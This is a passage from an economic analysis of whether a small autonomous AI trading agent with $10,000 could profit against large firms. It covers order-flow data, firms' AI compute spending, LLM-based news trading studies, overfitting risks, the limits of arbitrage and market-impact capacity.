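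Six wholesalers receive more than 90% of American retail orders, according to an SEC estimate cited by the Cato Institute. For each order it fills, a wholesaler knows which broker sent it, what price the customer got, and what the market price was a few minutes later. It can use these records to estimate how much it loses to adverse selection on each broker's orders, and so how good a price it can afford to offer.

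Suppose a share's price typically moves by 10 bp in five minutes, up or down, for all sorts of reasons. The wholesaler loses 0.3 bp per order to adverse selection, on average, but it does not know this and has to estimate it from past orders. The standard error of the estimate, its typical error, is 10 bp divided by the square root of the number of orders. A cautious wholesaler might charge its estimated loss plus two standard errors:

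| Past orders | Standard error | Charge per order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 bp | 2.30 bp |
| 10,000 | 0.10 bp | 0.50 bp |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 bp | 0.32 bp |

If a share costs $100 and has a two-cent spread, a customer who trades at the displayed price pays 1 bp more than the midpoint. A wholesaler with 100 past orders cannot safely match that price, but one with 10,000 can charge only 0.5 bp. Brokers compare the prices their customers have received and send more orders to the wholesalers that did well, which gives those wholesalers more data to improve their estimates.

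An entrant needs the safety margin because, when several wholesalers compete, the one that most underestimates its losses offers the best price and so tends to win the orders it has mispriced.

In this example, going from 10,000 orders to a million lowers the charge by only 0.18 bp, so the benefit of more data shrinks quickly. But a large wholesaler can use the extra orders to distinguish between brokers, stocks and order sizes. A million orders divided among 10 brokers, 100 stocks and 5 order sizes leaves only 200 in each group. The records also go out of date as customers and markets change, so a competitor that obtained last year's data would still need a steady supply of new orders.

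Retail customers are attractive to wholesalers. SEC figures cited in Global Trading's *Who's More Competitive* show that wholesalers earned $1.67 in spread for every dollar they lost to adverse selection on retail orders, while market makers on exchanges earned 72 cents. Wholesalers must still pay brokers and their own running costs, and market makers also receive exchange rebates, so these figures are not profit margins. Retail customers get a share too. Global Trading's *Six market makers delivered $461m price improvement for US retail in April* reports that six large firms gave them prices $461 million better in total than the best displayed prices in April 2025.

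None of these figures isolates the value of the data. A few large firms might dominate wholesaling even without it, because they can spread the cost of their technology over more orders.

Outsiders can only partly reconstruct the order flow from public records. Katona and colleagues identified individual investors' trades by looking for prices with fractions of a cent, which wholesalers often use. They cite a trading experiment in which this method missed 65% of individuals' trades. A wholesaler can learn from every order it has filled, though it generally may not trade ahead of a customer's order that it is still holding.

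### Learning from one's own orders

Any trader who posts orders also learns how often they fill and what the price does next. In the earlier example, the agent's order filled every time the price fell but only a few of the times it rose, which the agent could not have learned from a list of past trades. A full history of the order book would help, but the agent would still have to guess its place in the queue and how others would have responded to its order.

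The agent can run the experiment with real one-share orders, which would cost very little. It needs about 6,400 orders to measure a fill rate of about 20% to within one percentage point. At 100 orders a day, that takes 64 trading days and $934 in running costs. A firm that posts a million orders a day posts that many in two and a half minutes.

The agent's result would also apply only to one kind of order under one set of conditions. Repeating the test for 20 combinations of shares and times of day would take about five years at the same rate, and the early results would be out of date before the last test finished.

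This matters much less for a taker that holds positions for days. Such a trader needs to know only roughly what a round trip costs, which it can learn from a few dozen trades in large companies' shares. It can also ignore market impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price, because an order for $10,000 of a large company's shares has almost no effect. Large firms study their impact closely because buying $50 million of a share can push the price up before the order is complete.

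### Does data favour large firms?

The best-known version of the economic theory that data helps large companies grow is about the companies whose shares investors buy, not trading firms. Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2018) argue in *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* that a large company has a longer history and more activity, which give investors more data to analyse. This analysis makes the company's shares less risky to hold, so the company can raise money more cheaply and grow further. If they are right, investors direct most of their computing power at large companies, and small ones get less scrutiny.

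*Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the wholesaler's position. In its model, firms accumulate data as they do business, so large firms collect more, and they also spend more on experiments. Small firms that are good at using data can still overtake larger ones if they can pay for early losses. High-frequency firms in Sweden lost money on average for two months after they began trading a new share. They had other business to cover those losses, but a newcomer agent has only its $10,000.

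One might expect language models to narrow the gap, since everyone can rent the same ones. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on hedge funds in *Generative AI and Asset Management*. They had ChatGPT analyse companies' earnings calls, then measured how well its answers explained each fund manager's trades beyond what ordinary financial figures could explain. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies were using generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% in 2024.

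A move from the bottom quarter to the top quarter of reliance on AI was associated with a gain of 2 to 4 percentage points a year in risk-adjusted returns. But the gains went to large, older and more active hedge fund companies. Small and young ones did not benefit significantly, and neither did other kinds of investment company. Companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release benefited much more than those that had not.

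Sheng and colleagues inferred AI use from trades, although a survey of fund managers gave similar adoption rates. They did not assign AI to funds at random, so the successful users may have been better investors in other ways. The study also provides little evidence about very small traders, because it relies on quarterly reports that only managers with at least $100 million of American shares have to file. That threshold is 10,000 times the newcomer agent's capital.

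## How do trading firms use AI, and what does that leave to a weaker model?

Trading firms used AI long before ChatGPT, mainly in statistical models that learn to forecast prices from past market data. They now also use language models to read text and automate research. A stronger model helps with all three uses, but each also requires more than a model.

| Use | What a stronger model improves | What it still needs |
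|---|---|---|
| Forecasting prices from market data | Slightly more accurate forecasts | Detailed order data, computing power, very low trading costs |
| Reading news and filings | Fewer misread documents, especially complicated ones | Cheap trading and shares to borrow for shorting |
| Research and programming | More ideas tested each week | Data that rivals lack and a way to reject false discoveries |

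A newcomer agent can rent a language model to do reading and research for a few dollars a day. Established firms' largest purchases seem to be for forecasting.

### What the firms have bought

Jane Street's spending is the best documented. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to the cloud platform of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares (CoreWeave, 2026). It then agreed to pay the data-centre company Crusoe roughly $13 billion over five years, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*, which relays Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Crusoe contract alone averages $2.6 billion a year, or about 7% of the firm's 2025 trading revenue. Its daily average is $7.1 million, compared with the $10 a day that the newcomer agent spends.

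The firm also runs its own machines. Jane Street's *Street View* describes a data centre in Texas with 4,032 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per chip, that many would cost about $290,000 a day, and the newcomer agent's whole budget would rent one for a little over three hours.

Ron Minsky, who co-leads technology at Jane Street, expects the firm to grow from tens of thousands of GPUs to hundreds of thousands before long, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, which relays another Bloomberg report. The firm has begun talks about a new data centre of 100 to 200 megawatts but has not settled on a site or a final size. It plans to train its own models there for tasks such as forecasting asset prices.

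McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* relies mainly on the firms' websites and job advertisements, so most of the figures below are the firms' own claims.

| Firm | Computing power, as the firm describes it | Cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | over 25,000 GPUs | – |
| Jane Street | tens of thousands of high-end GPUs | CoreWeave, Crusoe |
| Hudson River Trading | "larger than most national labs" | CoreWeave, Lambda, Google, Amazon |
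| Jump Trading | thousands of GPUs and similar chips | – |
| Quadrature | 2,000 GPUs | – |
| Citadel Securities | – | Google |

XTX gives the most definite figure, up from 20,000 in 2024. Hudson River Trading's description is very vague. Citadel Securities signed a large contract with Google in 2024 and has since greatly increased its use of Google's chips. Citadel Securities told Bloomberg that the chips are four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper, though this surely depends on the task.

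These contracts are good evidence that the firms expect more computing power to increase their profits, but much weaker evidence that it already has. Jane Street had record revenue before most of this capacity was available, and its stake in CoreWeave gives it a second reason to want the cloud business to grow. A CoreWeave executive said that Jane Street "operates like a frontier lab", but Jane Street had just agreed to spend $6 billion with his company.

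### Forecasting prices

A forecasting model uses recent trades, changes in the order book and moves in related assets to predict a quantity such as the price change over the next ten minutes. To train it, a firm runs it on millions of past moments, compares each forecast with what happened next, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The firm then tests the model on later data not used in training.

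Even a valuable forecast is wrong almost as often as it is right. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of a price change and ρ the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If both follow a bell curve, a trader who buys on every positive forecast and sells on every negative one earns, before costs, an average of

0.8 × ρ × σ.

With a typical ten-minute move of 20 bp and a correlation of 0.05, that is 0.8 bp per trade. The forecast then explains only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in prices. Now suppose that a round trip costs a firm 0.6 bp and the newcomer agent 1 bp:

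| Correlation | Gain before costs | Firm's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 bp | +0.20 bp | −0.20 bp |
| 0.06 | 0.96 bp | +0.36 bp | −0.04 bp |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the firm's profit by 80%, which helps explain why a firm with billions in revenue would spend billions on better forecasts. The newcomer would lose money on average even with the better model.

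The newcomer could do better by trading only on unusually large forecasts. At a correlation of 0.05, trades on the largest 5% or so of forecasts would earn about 2.4 bp each before costs and 1.4 bp after. But other firms' models probably pick out many of the same moments, and faster firms can trade first.

Large models are also slow. Minsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some of Jane Street's strategies have to respond in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading said that language models predict well one minute ahead but are "not fast enough to monetize it". Much of Khoury's job is finding the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

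Blockworks claims that no off-the-shelf model from OpenAI or Anthropic could do this work, but it cites no test and tends to conflate language models with trading firms' own forecasting models. The claim is still plausible, because commercial language models learn mostly from text, while a Jane Street researcher says the firm's largest datasets are petabytes (millions of gigabytes) in size.

The newcomer agent can leave the forecasting to an ordinary program trained on a rented server, and a fairly weak language model can write the code for it. Getting the order-book histories and running enough experiments is harder. Minsky says that even Jane Street has many ideas it cannot try for lack of computing power.

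### Reading the news

Language models are much better than older software at working out what a headline implies. Lopez-Lira and Tang give an example from December 2023, when the health insurer Cigna dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced a buyback of its own shares. A data vendor's software scored this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 called it bad news because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover at a higher price.

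The strategy earned 34 bp a day before costs, with 26 bp from shorting after bad news and only 8 bp from buying after good news. For companies below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange, the next day's return was 98 bp higher after a headline that GPT-4 rated good than after one it rated bad. For larger companies the gap was 17 bp. Among the largest third of companies, prices did not drift after bad news.

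The strategy also made money on larger companies. Over 32 months it gained about 700% before costs. Without small companies and shares priced at $5 or less, it still gained over 300%, growing at about two-thirds of the original daily rate.

The strategy also replaced about 190% of one side's value each day. At 10 bp a round trip, costs would have taken 19 bp of the 34 bp daily return, leaving 15 bp. A newcomer with $10,000 on each side would have made $15 a day, just above the $14.60 it needs. When Lopez-Lira and Tang slowed trading by moving only a quarter of the way to the new positions each day, turnover fell to 46%, but the Sharpe ratio after costs rose only from 1.29 to 1.34.

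A small account might manage 10 bp. The strategy trades in the opening and closing auctions, where everyone gets the same price and there is no spread to pay. Some retail brokers accept orders for these auctions, and $10,000 divided among dozens of companies would rarely move a price. But the calculation leaves out the fees for borrowing shares, which can be high for the small companies that were the best bets.

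The type of news also made a difference. Prices reacted fully and at once to earnings reports, partnerships and clinical trials, so reading those headlines correctly earned nothing the next day. They drifted after some less prominent news:

| Type of news | Next-day drift in the direction GPT-4 predicted | GPT-4's lead over the weaker GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 22.3 bp | 0.9 bp |
| Executives' dealings in their own company's shares | 26.3 bp | 13.8 bp |
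| Healthcare conferences | 34.2 bp | 20.4 bp |

Dividend news is the most encouraging case for a newcomer agent, because GPT-3.5 interpreted the headlines about as well as GPT-4 did. If prices drift after news that a weak model can interpret, other traders are probably deterred by the cost or risk of the trade, which a better model would not remove. However, these figures are from 2021 to 2024 and leave out costs. When researchers compare many types of news, a few will also look profitable by luck.

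### Did wider use remove the profit?

The headline strategy's Sharpe ratio fell in every period of the study. For a ratio measured over a year or less, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error | What traders could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | GPT-3.5 from March, ChatGPT from November |
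| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | GPT-4 from March |
| Jan–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | GPT-4 |

The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fall from 2023 to 2024 could easily be due to chance.

It is harder to attribute the whole decline to language models because the ratio had nearly halved by 2022, and ChatGPT did not come out until November of that year. Hedge funds were increasing their use of generative AI in 2022, but they could not have been using GPT-4. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

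The strategy's average return also overstates what a trader could have earned, because its two best periods came before GPT-4 was on sale, when nobody could have traded on its answers. If volatility was constant, the strategy earned about 27 bp a day in 2023 and 14 bp in early 2024. After trading costs of 10 bp per round trip, it would have made about 8 bp a day in 2023 and lost about 5 bp in early 2024.

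Newer studies do not settle whether the decline continued. Wang's 2026 test covered only earnings announcements by large companies, a type of news that produced no drift even in the earlier study. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) claims that agentic AI predicts share returns. But predicting returns does not guarantee a profit, since the headline strategy also predicted them and still lost money at a cost of 20 bp a round trip.

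### If everyone can rent the same model

One argument says that a public model cannot give anyone a lasting advantage, because rivals can use it too. Suppose good news raises a share's value by 100 bp, and traders without a language model recognise only 60 bp of that on the first day. If a fraction *a* of the money in the market follows a model that reads the news correctly, the first price reflects 100*a* + 60(1 − *a*), which leaves a later drift of

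40 × (1 − *a*) bp.

The drift is 40 bp when no one uses the model and 20 bp when half the money is traded on it. At 75% the drift is 10 bp, so a newcomer that pays 10 bp to trade makes no profit. A firm that pays 2 bp can profit until that share reaches 95%. Even though everyone here has the same model, the traders with the lowest costs take the last of the profit.

Lopez-Lira and Tang reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. As more traders trade on the same readings, the profit shrinks, though some predictability remains because correcting a price carries risk. In an April 2024 version of the paper, they argued that language models would affect markets differently from earlier machine learning because so many people gained access at once. A firm that builds a forecasting model in secret may profit from it for years, while thousands of traders can start using a new commercial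 model the day it comes out.

The argument is convincing only when traders give the same model the same information, such as a public headline. If a wholesaler put its records of customer orders into a rented model, no rival could reproduce the answer. An agent that finds a source nobody else is watching, such as a local regulator's notices, has the same advantage, but only until someone else starts watching.

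Users of the same model may also share its mistakes. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) cites work by Leland Bybee in which ChatGPT, like professional forecasters, tended to expect recent trends to continue. If thousands of accounts traded on that expectation together, they could push a price too far and create an opportunity for someone with a different model.

Markets with fewer professional traders may adjust more slowly. Lopez-Lira expects the headline strategy to work better outside the United States, according to i3 Invest's *Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Assistant Professor at the University of Florida*. His reasoning is sensible, but he and Tang had no data from other countries to test it, and shares in such markets often cost more to trade.

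### How much does a weaker model lose?

Openly available models were far behind GPT-4 in the headline study. The largest version of Llama 2 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.97, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4. Llama 2's ratio may be inflated, because its training data ran to September 2022 and so overlapped with the first year of the test. DistilBART-MNLI, an older and much smaller open model, scored 1.26, so size alone did not determine performance. The smallest and oldest models all lost money.

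A weak model can make up for some of its missing understanding if it has enough training data. Lopez-Lira and Tang also used MiniLM, a small free program that turns each headline into a list of 384 numbers, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict returns from those numbers. The combination scored 1.42 on overnight news, where they had about 106,000 examples. It scored only 0.79 on news released during the trading day, where they had 26,000 examples and GPT-4 scored 2.63 without any training on returns.

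The best open models of late 2026 still trail the best closed ones on general tests, but they are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023. High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative fund manager, is partly responsible for that improvement, because its founder also set up DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. A newcomer agent with a modest open model could probably read the headlines in the study at least as well as GPT-4 did.

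That does not mean it would earn the 2021 returns, because rivals' models have improved too. Suppose every model now reads easy headlines correctly, so prices adjust to them at once. On hard headlines the price still drifts by 40 bp over the next day. A model that gets the direction right 8 times in 10 earns

(8 × 40 − 2 × 40) ÷ 10 = 24 bp

a trade, and one that is right 6 times in 10 earns 8 bp. If a round trip costs 7 bp, the stronger model keeps 17 bp and the weaker one keeps 1 bp, although both would get nearly full marks on a test made up mostly of easy headlines. The newcomer's lag matters because the remaining profit is in the cases where the models differ.

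In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory, a model must reach a minimum quality to trade at a profit, and that minimum rises as other traders get better at processing news. A model that was good enough in 2023 may therefore be too weak in 2026.

The agent can afford a stronger model for this task. The study covered about 240 headlines per trading day. Even at a generous estimate of one cent each, using a stronger commercial model to read them all would cost $2.40, about a quarter of the agent's daily budget. The lag matters more for an agent that cannot buy from the leading developers and must run an open model itself, or for long research projects that need far more model calls.

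### Agents that do research

A research agent proposes an idea, finds the data, writes the code to test it, examines the result and tries again. Ken Griffin of Citadel, long one of the industry's best-known sceptics, has given the clearest account of such agents at a large trading firm.

In October 2025, Citadel's Ken Griffin told a private investor conference that generative AI improved productivity, but "for uncovering alpha it just falls short", according to attendees cited in Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025). In January 2026, he said at Davos that AI's output looked impressive but was "all garbage" beneath the surface. By May, he was telling an audience at Stanford that agents at Citadel were doing work in hours or days that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. He had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed"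 about what this would do to society (Lichtenberg, *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as 'garbage'*, 2026).

Griffin changed his mind about how much research AI can do, and his account is valuable because he had no obvious reason to abandon his scepticism so publicly. But he gave no trading results and did not say that the agents had found any alpha, so his remarks in May are compatible with his doubts in October. He also put the gain in software engineering at a modest 15% to 25%.

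The hiring market suggests that agents have not replaced the best researchers. First-year pay for people with doctorates in machine learning and related fields is typically $450,000 to $650,000, according to a recruiter quoted in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers have left the hedge fund Two Sigma for Anthropic. A few Google DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump and Citadel Securities.

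Faster research also produces false discoveries faster. Suppose an agent tests a large number of independent strategies, all of them worthless, on one year of past prices. Each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck spreads the measured ratios around zero with a standard error of about 1. The best of them will look like this, on average:

| Worthless strategies tested | Sharpe ratio of the best one |
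|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

After 1,000 attempts, the agent would have a strategy that looked better than the GPT-4 headline strategy but was certain to lose money after costs. A stronger model might propose more sensible ideas and catch more of its own coding errors, but it cannot tell luck from skill using only one year of prices.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, list other ways published results can mislead. One is data leakage, such as the remembered outcomes in Wang's test. Another is the illiquidity premium, the extra return that investors tend to earn on shares that are hard to trade. A strategy that happens to buy such shares can look like good forecasting, but the trader may not get the reported returns when selling them.

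The obvious protection is to test the strategy on new data with real money. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of *S* needs about (2 ÷ *S*)² years of trading to be distinguished from luck by two standard errors, which is four years for a ratio of 1 and one year for a ratio of 2. The newcomer agent's $10,000 covers 1,000 days of running costs, so even if it broke even on its trades, it would run out of money before it could confirm any ratio below about 1.2.

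A large firm can learn much faster by pooling the results of many strategies. If it runs 100 unrelated strategies of equal risk, each with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the combined portfolio has a ratio of 10, and the firm needs about ten trading days to see that its research process works. It still does not know which individual strategies are good, but it can keep running them all.

### Who gains more from cheap research?

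Cheap research helps outsiders most with work they could not do before. For example, a study that takes a researcher on $550,000 a year two months costs the employer about $92,000 in pay, which a trader with a $10,000 account could never afford. If an agent can do the same study for $100, that trader can test a few ideas a month without having to persuade a manager or recruit a team.

But established firms can use the same agents on more data. An agent looking for useful pairs of datasets has 10 to try if it has 5 datasets, and 4,950 if it has 100. Most pairs will be useless, and a firm that tests thousands has to guard against more false discoveries, but it can also check the promising ones in many markets.

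The evidence from hedge funds favours large firms so far, since Sheng and colleagues found no significant benefit from generative AI for small ones. Citadel Securities looked for an advantage outside the models that anyone can rent. Victor and Weinberg report in *Wall Street Firm Citadel Securities Courts AI Startups for Trading Edge* that the firm told start-ups working on language models that it wanted to license their software or buy stakes in them.

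Large firms have to keep spending to stay ahead, however. Alex Davies, Jump's chief technology officer, told The Business Times that when a firm starts to trade on a good forecast, "markets will change underneath you". He contrasted this with translation, where the language does not get harder because a machine has learned it. Last year's billion-dollar model may therefore be worth little next year, and a newcomer does not have to match everything an established firm has ever built.

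Cheap research also changes which ideas are worth testing. Nobody would pay a researcher $92,000 to find a trade that earns $3,000 a year, but a $100 search might be worthwhile for a newcomer agent. A large firm's agents could find the same trade for $100, but $3,000 would barely cover the staff time needed to approve it.

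## Which profitable trades do large firms leave alone?

A newcomer agent could support itself on trades too small to interest a large firm, if it could find them. Economic theory gives a good reason to expect some profitable trades to remain, but it implies a smaller gain for whoever finds them than one might hope.

### Why prices leave something to find

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that prices can never reflect everything traders could find out. If they did, a trader who had paid for research would do no better than one who had only looked at the price. Traders would then stop paying for research, prices would stop reflecting it, and research would become profitable again.

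In their model, any trader can pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's return. Everyone else sees only the price. They can infer some of this information from the price, because informed traders bid it up when they expect a high return, but the price also moves with random changes in supply. As more traders pay for research, the price reflects more of what they know, and each has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. The advantage of being informed shrinks until the two groups are equally well off.

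Their equations imply that the fraction of the informed traders' knowledge still missing from the price is then

(e^(2ac) − 1) ÷ n,

where e is the constant 2.718, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance in returns that research can predict divided by the variance it cannot. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, about 10.5% of the knowledge is missing. If research costs half as much, only 5.1% is missing. Cheap AI research should therefore make prices more accurate and leave less to find.

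Informed traders in this model earn just enough to cover their research costs. They all pay the same amount for research, so none has an edge. A newcomer makes a net profit only if its research costs less than its rivals' or if it researches something they have not.

### Why known mispricings can last

A price can also stay wrong after traders have noticed it, because correcting it takes money and involves risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, give the example of a German government bond contract that costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If both prices move to DM242,500, the trader gains DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader has to pay in another DM5,000 at once. A trader without the cash must close the position at a loss, even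 though the gap has grown to DM10,000 and the trade now offers twice the original profit.

Fund managers have a further problem, because their investors may take a loss as a sign of incompetence and withdraw money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that earns a gross return x (0.9 after a 10% loss) has its money multiplied by

kx + 1 − k,

where k measures how strongly investors react. A $100 million fund that loses 10% has $90 million left if k is 1, but only $70 million if k is 3. It therefore has least to invest when prices are furthest from their proper values.

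Something like this happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Funds that specialised in cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of their investors' money and had to sell. Many shut down before they could profit from the recovery. *Slow Moving Capital* describes another episode, in which price gaps stayed wide for several months after the market recovered, arguably because investors had withdrawn money from the traders who would normally close the gaps.

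The argument applies more to hedge funds than to a firm like Jane Street, which trades its own money. The newcomer agent has no investors to lose either, but it pays $10 a day in running costs whether or not prices have corrected. A mispricing that survives because it is risky to bet against is therefore not a good trade for an agent with $10,000.

Shleifer and Vishny also considered whether millions of traders, each taking a small position, could correct prices without much capital. They rejected the idea mainly because small traders typically lack the knowledge to do so. Cheap language models weaken that objection, so agents might be able to take trades that small investors used to miss.

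### When does a trade suit only the newcomer?

A profitable trade is available to the newcomer, and of no interest to a large firm, when two conditions hold:

newcomer's yearly profit > newcomer's cost of finding and running the trade

firm's yearly profit < firm's cost of finding and running the trade

Profit here means profit after trading costs. A large firm usually pays less to trade, so it may earn more from the same idea.

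Suppose a trade earns $20,000 a year for whoever makes it. A firm that needs $200,000 a year from a new strategy to cover staff and review ignores it. An agent that costs $3,650 a year can make the trade for a net profit of $16,350 a year.

The agent also needs enough capital. To make $20,000 a year from a $10,000 account, it has to earn 200%, or 80 bp every trading day. A trade that returns only 20% a year would need $100,000 to make that much. With $10,000, the agent would make $2,000, which does not cover its costs. A suitable trade must therefore have a small total profit but a very high return on capital.

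Other agents can also find the trade. If they share the $20,000 equally:

| Agents | Profit each | Left after $3,650 of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $16,350 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $6,350 |
| 5 | $4,000 | $350 |
| 6 | $3,333 | −$317 |

A sixth agent would not cover its costs, so entry stops at five. Those five spend $18,250 of the $20,000 on running costs. If each agent cost $5 a day instead of $10, there would be room for ten, which would spend the same total and keep $175 a year each. Real competition would probably be harsher, since the agents would bid against one another and the fastest might take most of the trades.

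Copies of the same model are especially likely to choose the same trades. They have learned from the same text, and if their owners give them similar instructions and the same public data, they will tend to propose similar ideas. If 100 agents spread evenly across 20 separate trades worth $20,000 each, each agent would get $4,000, but if all 100 found the same trade, each would get $200. This crowding is a plausible inference, but nobody seems to have directly measured how often copies choose the same trade.

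Searching for ideas can also use up the agent's budget. Suppose a proper test of an idea costs $100 and one idea in 50 works. The agent would spend $5,000 on average to find one that works, which equals half its capital, or 500 days of its normal spending.

Large firms are automating their own research, which lowers the profit they need from each trade. If the firm in the example cut its cost from $200,000 to $15,000, it would take the $20,000 trade itself. It could also review similar small trades together. A $200,000 review of 100 trades costs $2,000 per trade, which is less than the agent spends. The agent's best protection is a small trade unlike any other, because a firm cannot easily approve it as part of a batch.

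### How much money can a trade absorb?

Some trades stay small however much money a firm has, because its own orders move the price. Capacity is the amount of money a strategy can absorb before its own trading removes the profit. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones, and by the time they have finished, the price has moved against them by an average of about

I = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V).

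Here Q is the size of the whole order, V is the value of a day's trading in that share, σ is the typical daily price move, and Y is a constant a little below 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

The best evidence for this formula comes from Japan. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify trading accounts, and fits the formula separately to 2,299 datasets on individual shares. The average power of Q was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and Y averaged 0.84. Trading patiently may not help much, since *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, finds that the impact does not depend on how long the trader takes to complete the order.

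*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found the same pattern in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same order, so this evidence is weaker than the Tokyo records. The estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.

The formula gives a rough estimate of capacity. Let g be the predicted gain on a trade after the spread and fees, and let I stand for the impact cost of the whole round trip, which is a simplification. The profit is

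Q × (g − Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)).

It is largest when impact has used up two-thirds of the predicted gain, which happens at

Q = V × (2g ÷ 3Yσ)².

Take a small company whose shares trade $1 million a day and typically move by 4%. If the agent predicts a gain of 50 bp after the spread and fees, and Y is 0.84, the results are:

| Size of order | Impact | Gain left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 16.8 bp | 33.2 bp | $8.30 |
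| $10,000 | 33.6 bp | 16.4 bp | $16.40 |
| $20,000 | 47.5 bp | 2.5 bp | $5 |
| $50,000 | 75.1 bp | −25.1 bp | −$126 |

The best order is almost exactly the size of the newcomer's account. Repeated every trading day, it would earn about $4,100 a year, or $450 more than the agent's running costs. A firm whose trading costs were 10 bp lower could place a slightly larger order and make about $7,100, still far below $200,000.

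For a large company whose shares trade $10 billion a day and typically move by 1.5%, a forecast of only 5 bp after costs would support a $7 million order and earn about $1,170 each time, or $290,000 a year. The forecast is a tenth as good but earns about 70 times as much, so a large firm has good reason to assign its researchers to large companies.

These numbers are rough. The Tokyo study covered only shares with more than 100,000 large orders, so applying the formula to the small company goes beyond the evidence. The best order size also depends heavily on Y, quadrupling if Y is halved.

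### Where might such trades be?

Three kinds of market seem to fit, though each has a cost that can make a worthless trade look profitable.

| Market | Why a large firm may stay away | What may explain the apparent profit |
|---|---|---|
| Very small shares | An order of a few thousand dollars moves the price | A wide spread, or high fees for borrowing shares to short |
| Illiquid contracts, such as options on small companies | Few contracts trade each day | No buyer at a fair price when the trader wants to sell |
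| Events that need slow reading, such as the terms of a share buyback | Each one is small and different | Money tied up while waiting, and a large loss if the event falls through |

There is some evidence that fast firms neglect small shares. In the London data, a quarter of the 250 shares ranked just below the FTSE 100 had almost no races, though the data did not cover the smallest companies. But the spread can make a losing trade in a small share look profitable. Suppose a share has a bid of $2.00 and an ask of $2.04, and the last trade of the day is at the bid on Monday and at the ask on Tuesday. A program that tests strategies on closing prices will record a 2% gain from buying on Monday and selling on Tuesday. A taker would have bought at $2.04 and sold at $2.00, losing about 2%. An agent that searches thousands of small shares for prices that bounce back will often find this pattern.

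Illiquid contracts cause a similar mistake. If an option has a bid of $0.40 and an ask of $0.60, the midpoint is $0.50. An agent that correctly values the option at $0.55 might conclude that it is 10% too cheap, but it would have to pay $0.60 to buy immediately. It could post a bid at $0.50 and wait, but whoever sells to it may know something it does not. Thinly traded coins and event contracts have the same problem.

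A language model may be better suited to trades that require careful reading rather than speed. Some companies that offer to buy back their own shares accept every share from holders of fewer than 100, but only a fraction from everyone else. If the shares trade at $48 and the company offers $50, an agent that buys 99 shares and tenders them makes $198. A large firm could not make more from this exception, because it applies only to small holdings. However, the company may cancel the offer, and the shares may then fall well below $48. The agent would also need 19 successful trades of this size a year to cover its running costs, and such offers may not be frequent enough.

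### What happened to published patterns?

Nobody publishes a list of small trades that work, so the closest evidence comes from patterns that academics have published. A typical study ranks companies by some characteristic, such as profitability or recent returns, and reports what a trader would have earned by buying the shares at one end of the ranking and shorting those at the other.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 patterns that 80 studies had found to predict stock returns, using data up to 2013. The patterns earned an average of 58.2 basis points a month before costs in the original samples. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of the samples and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

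The two stages help to separate luck from competition. If a pattern was partly luck, its return should fall as soon as the original sample ends, even before anyone has read about it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publication. Trading in the affected shares also increased after publication, which fits this explanation. But *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) points out that a decline alone does not prove that traders crowded in, because changes in risk, costs or the sample can produce the same decline.

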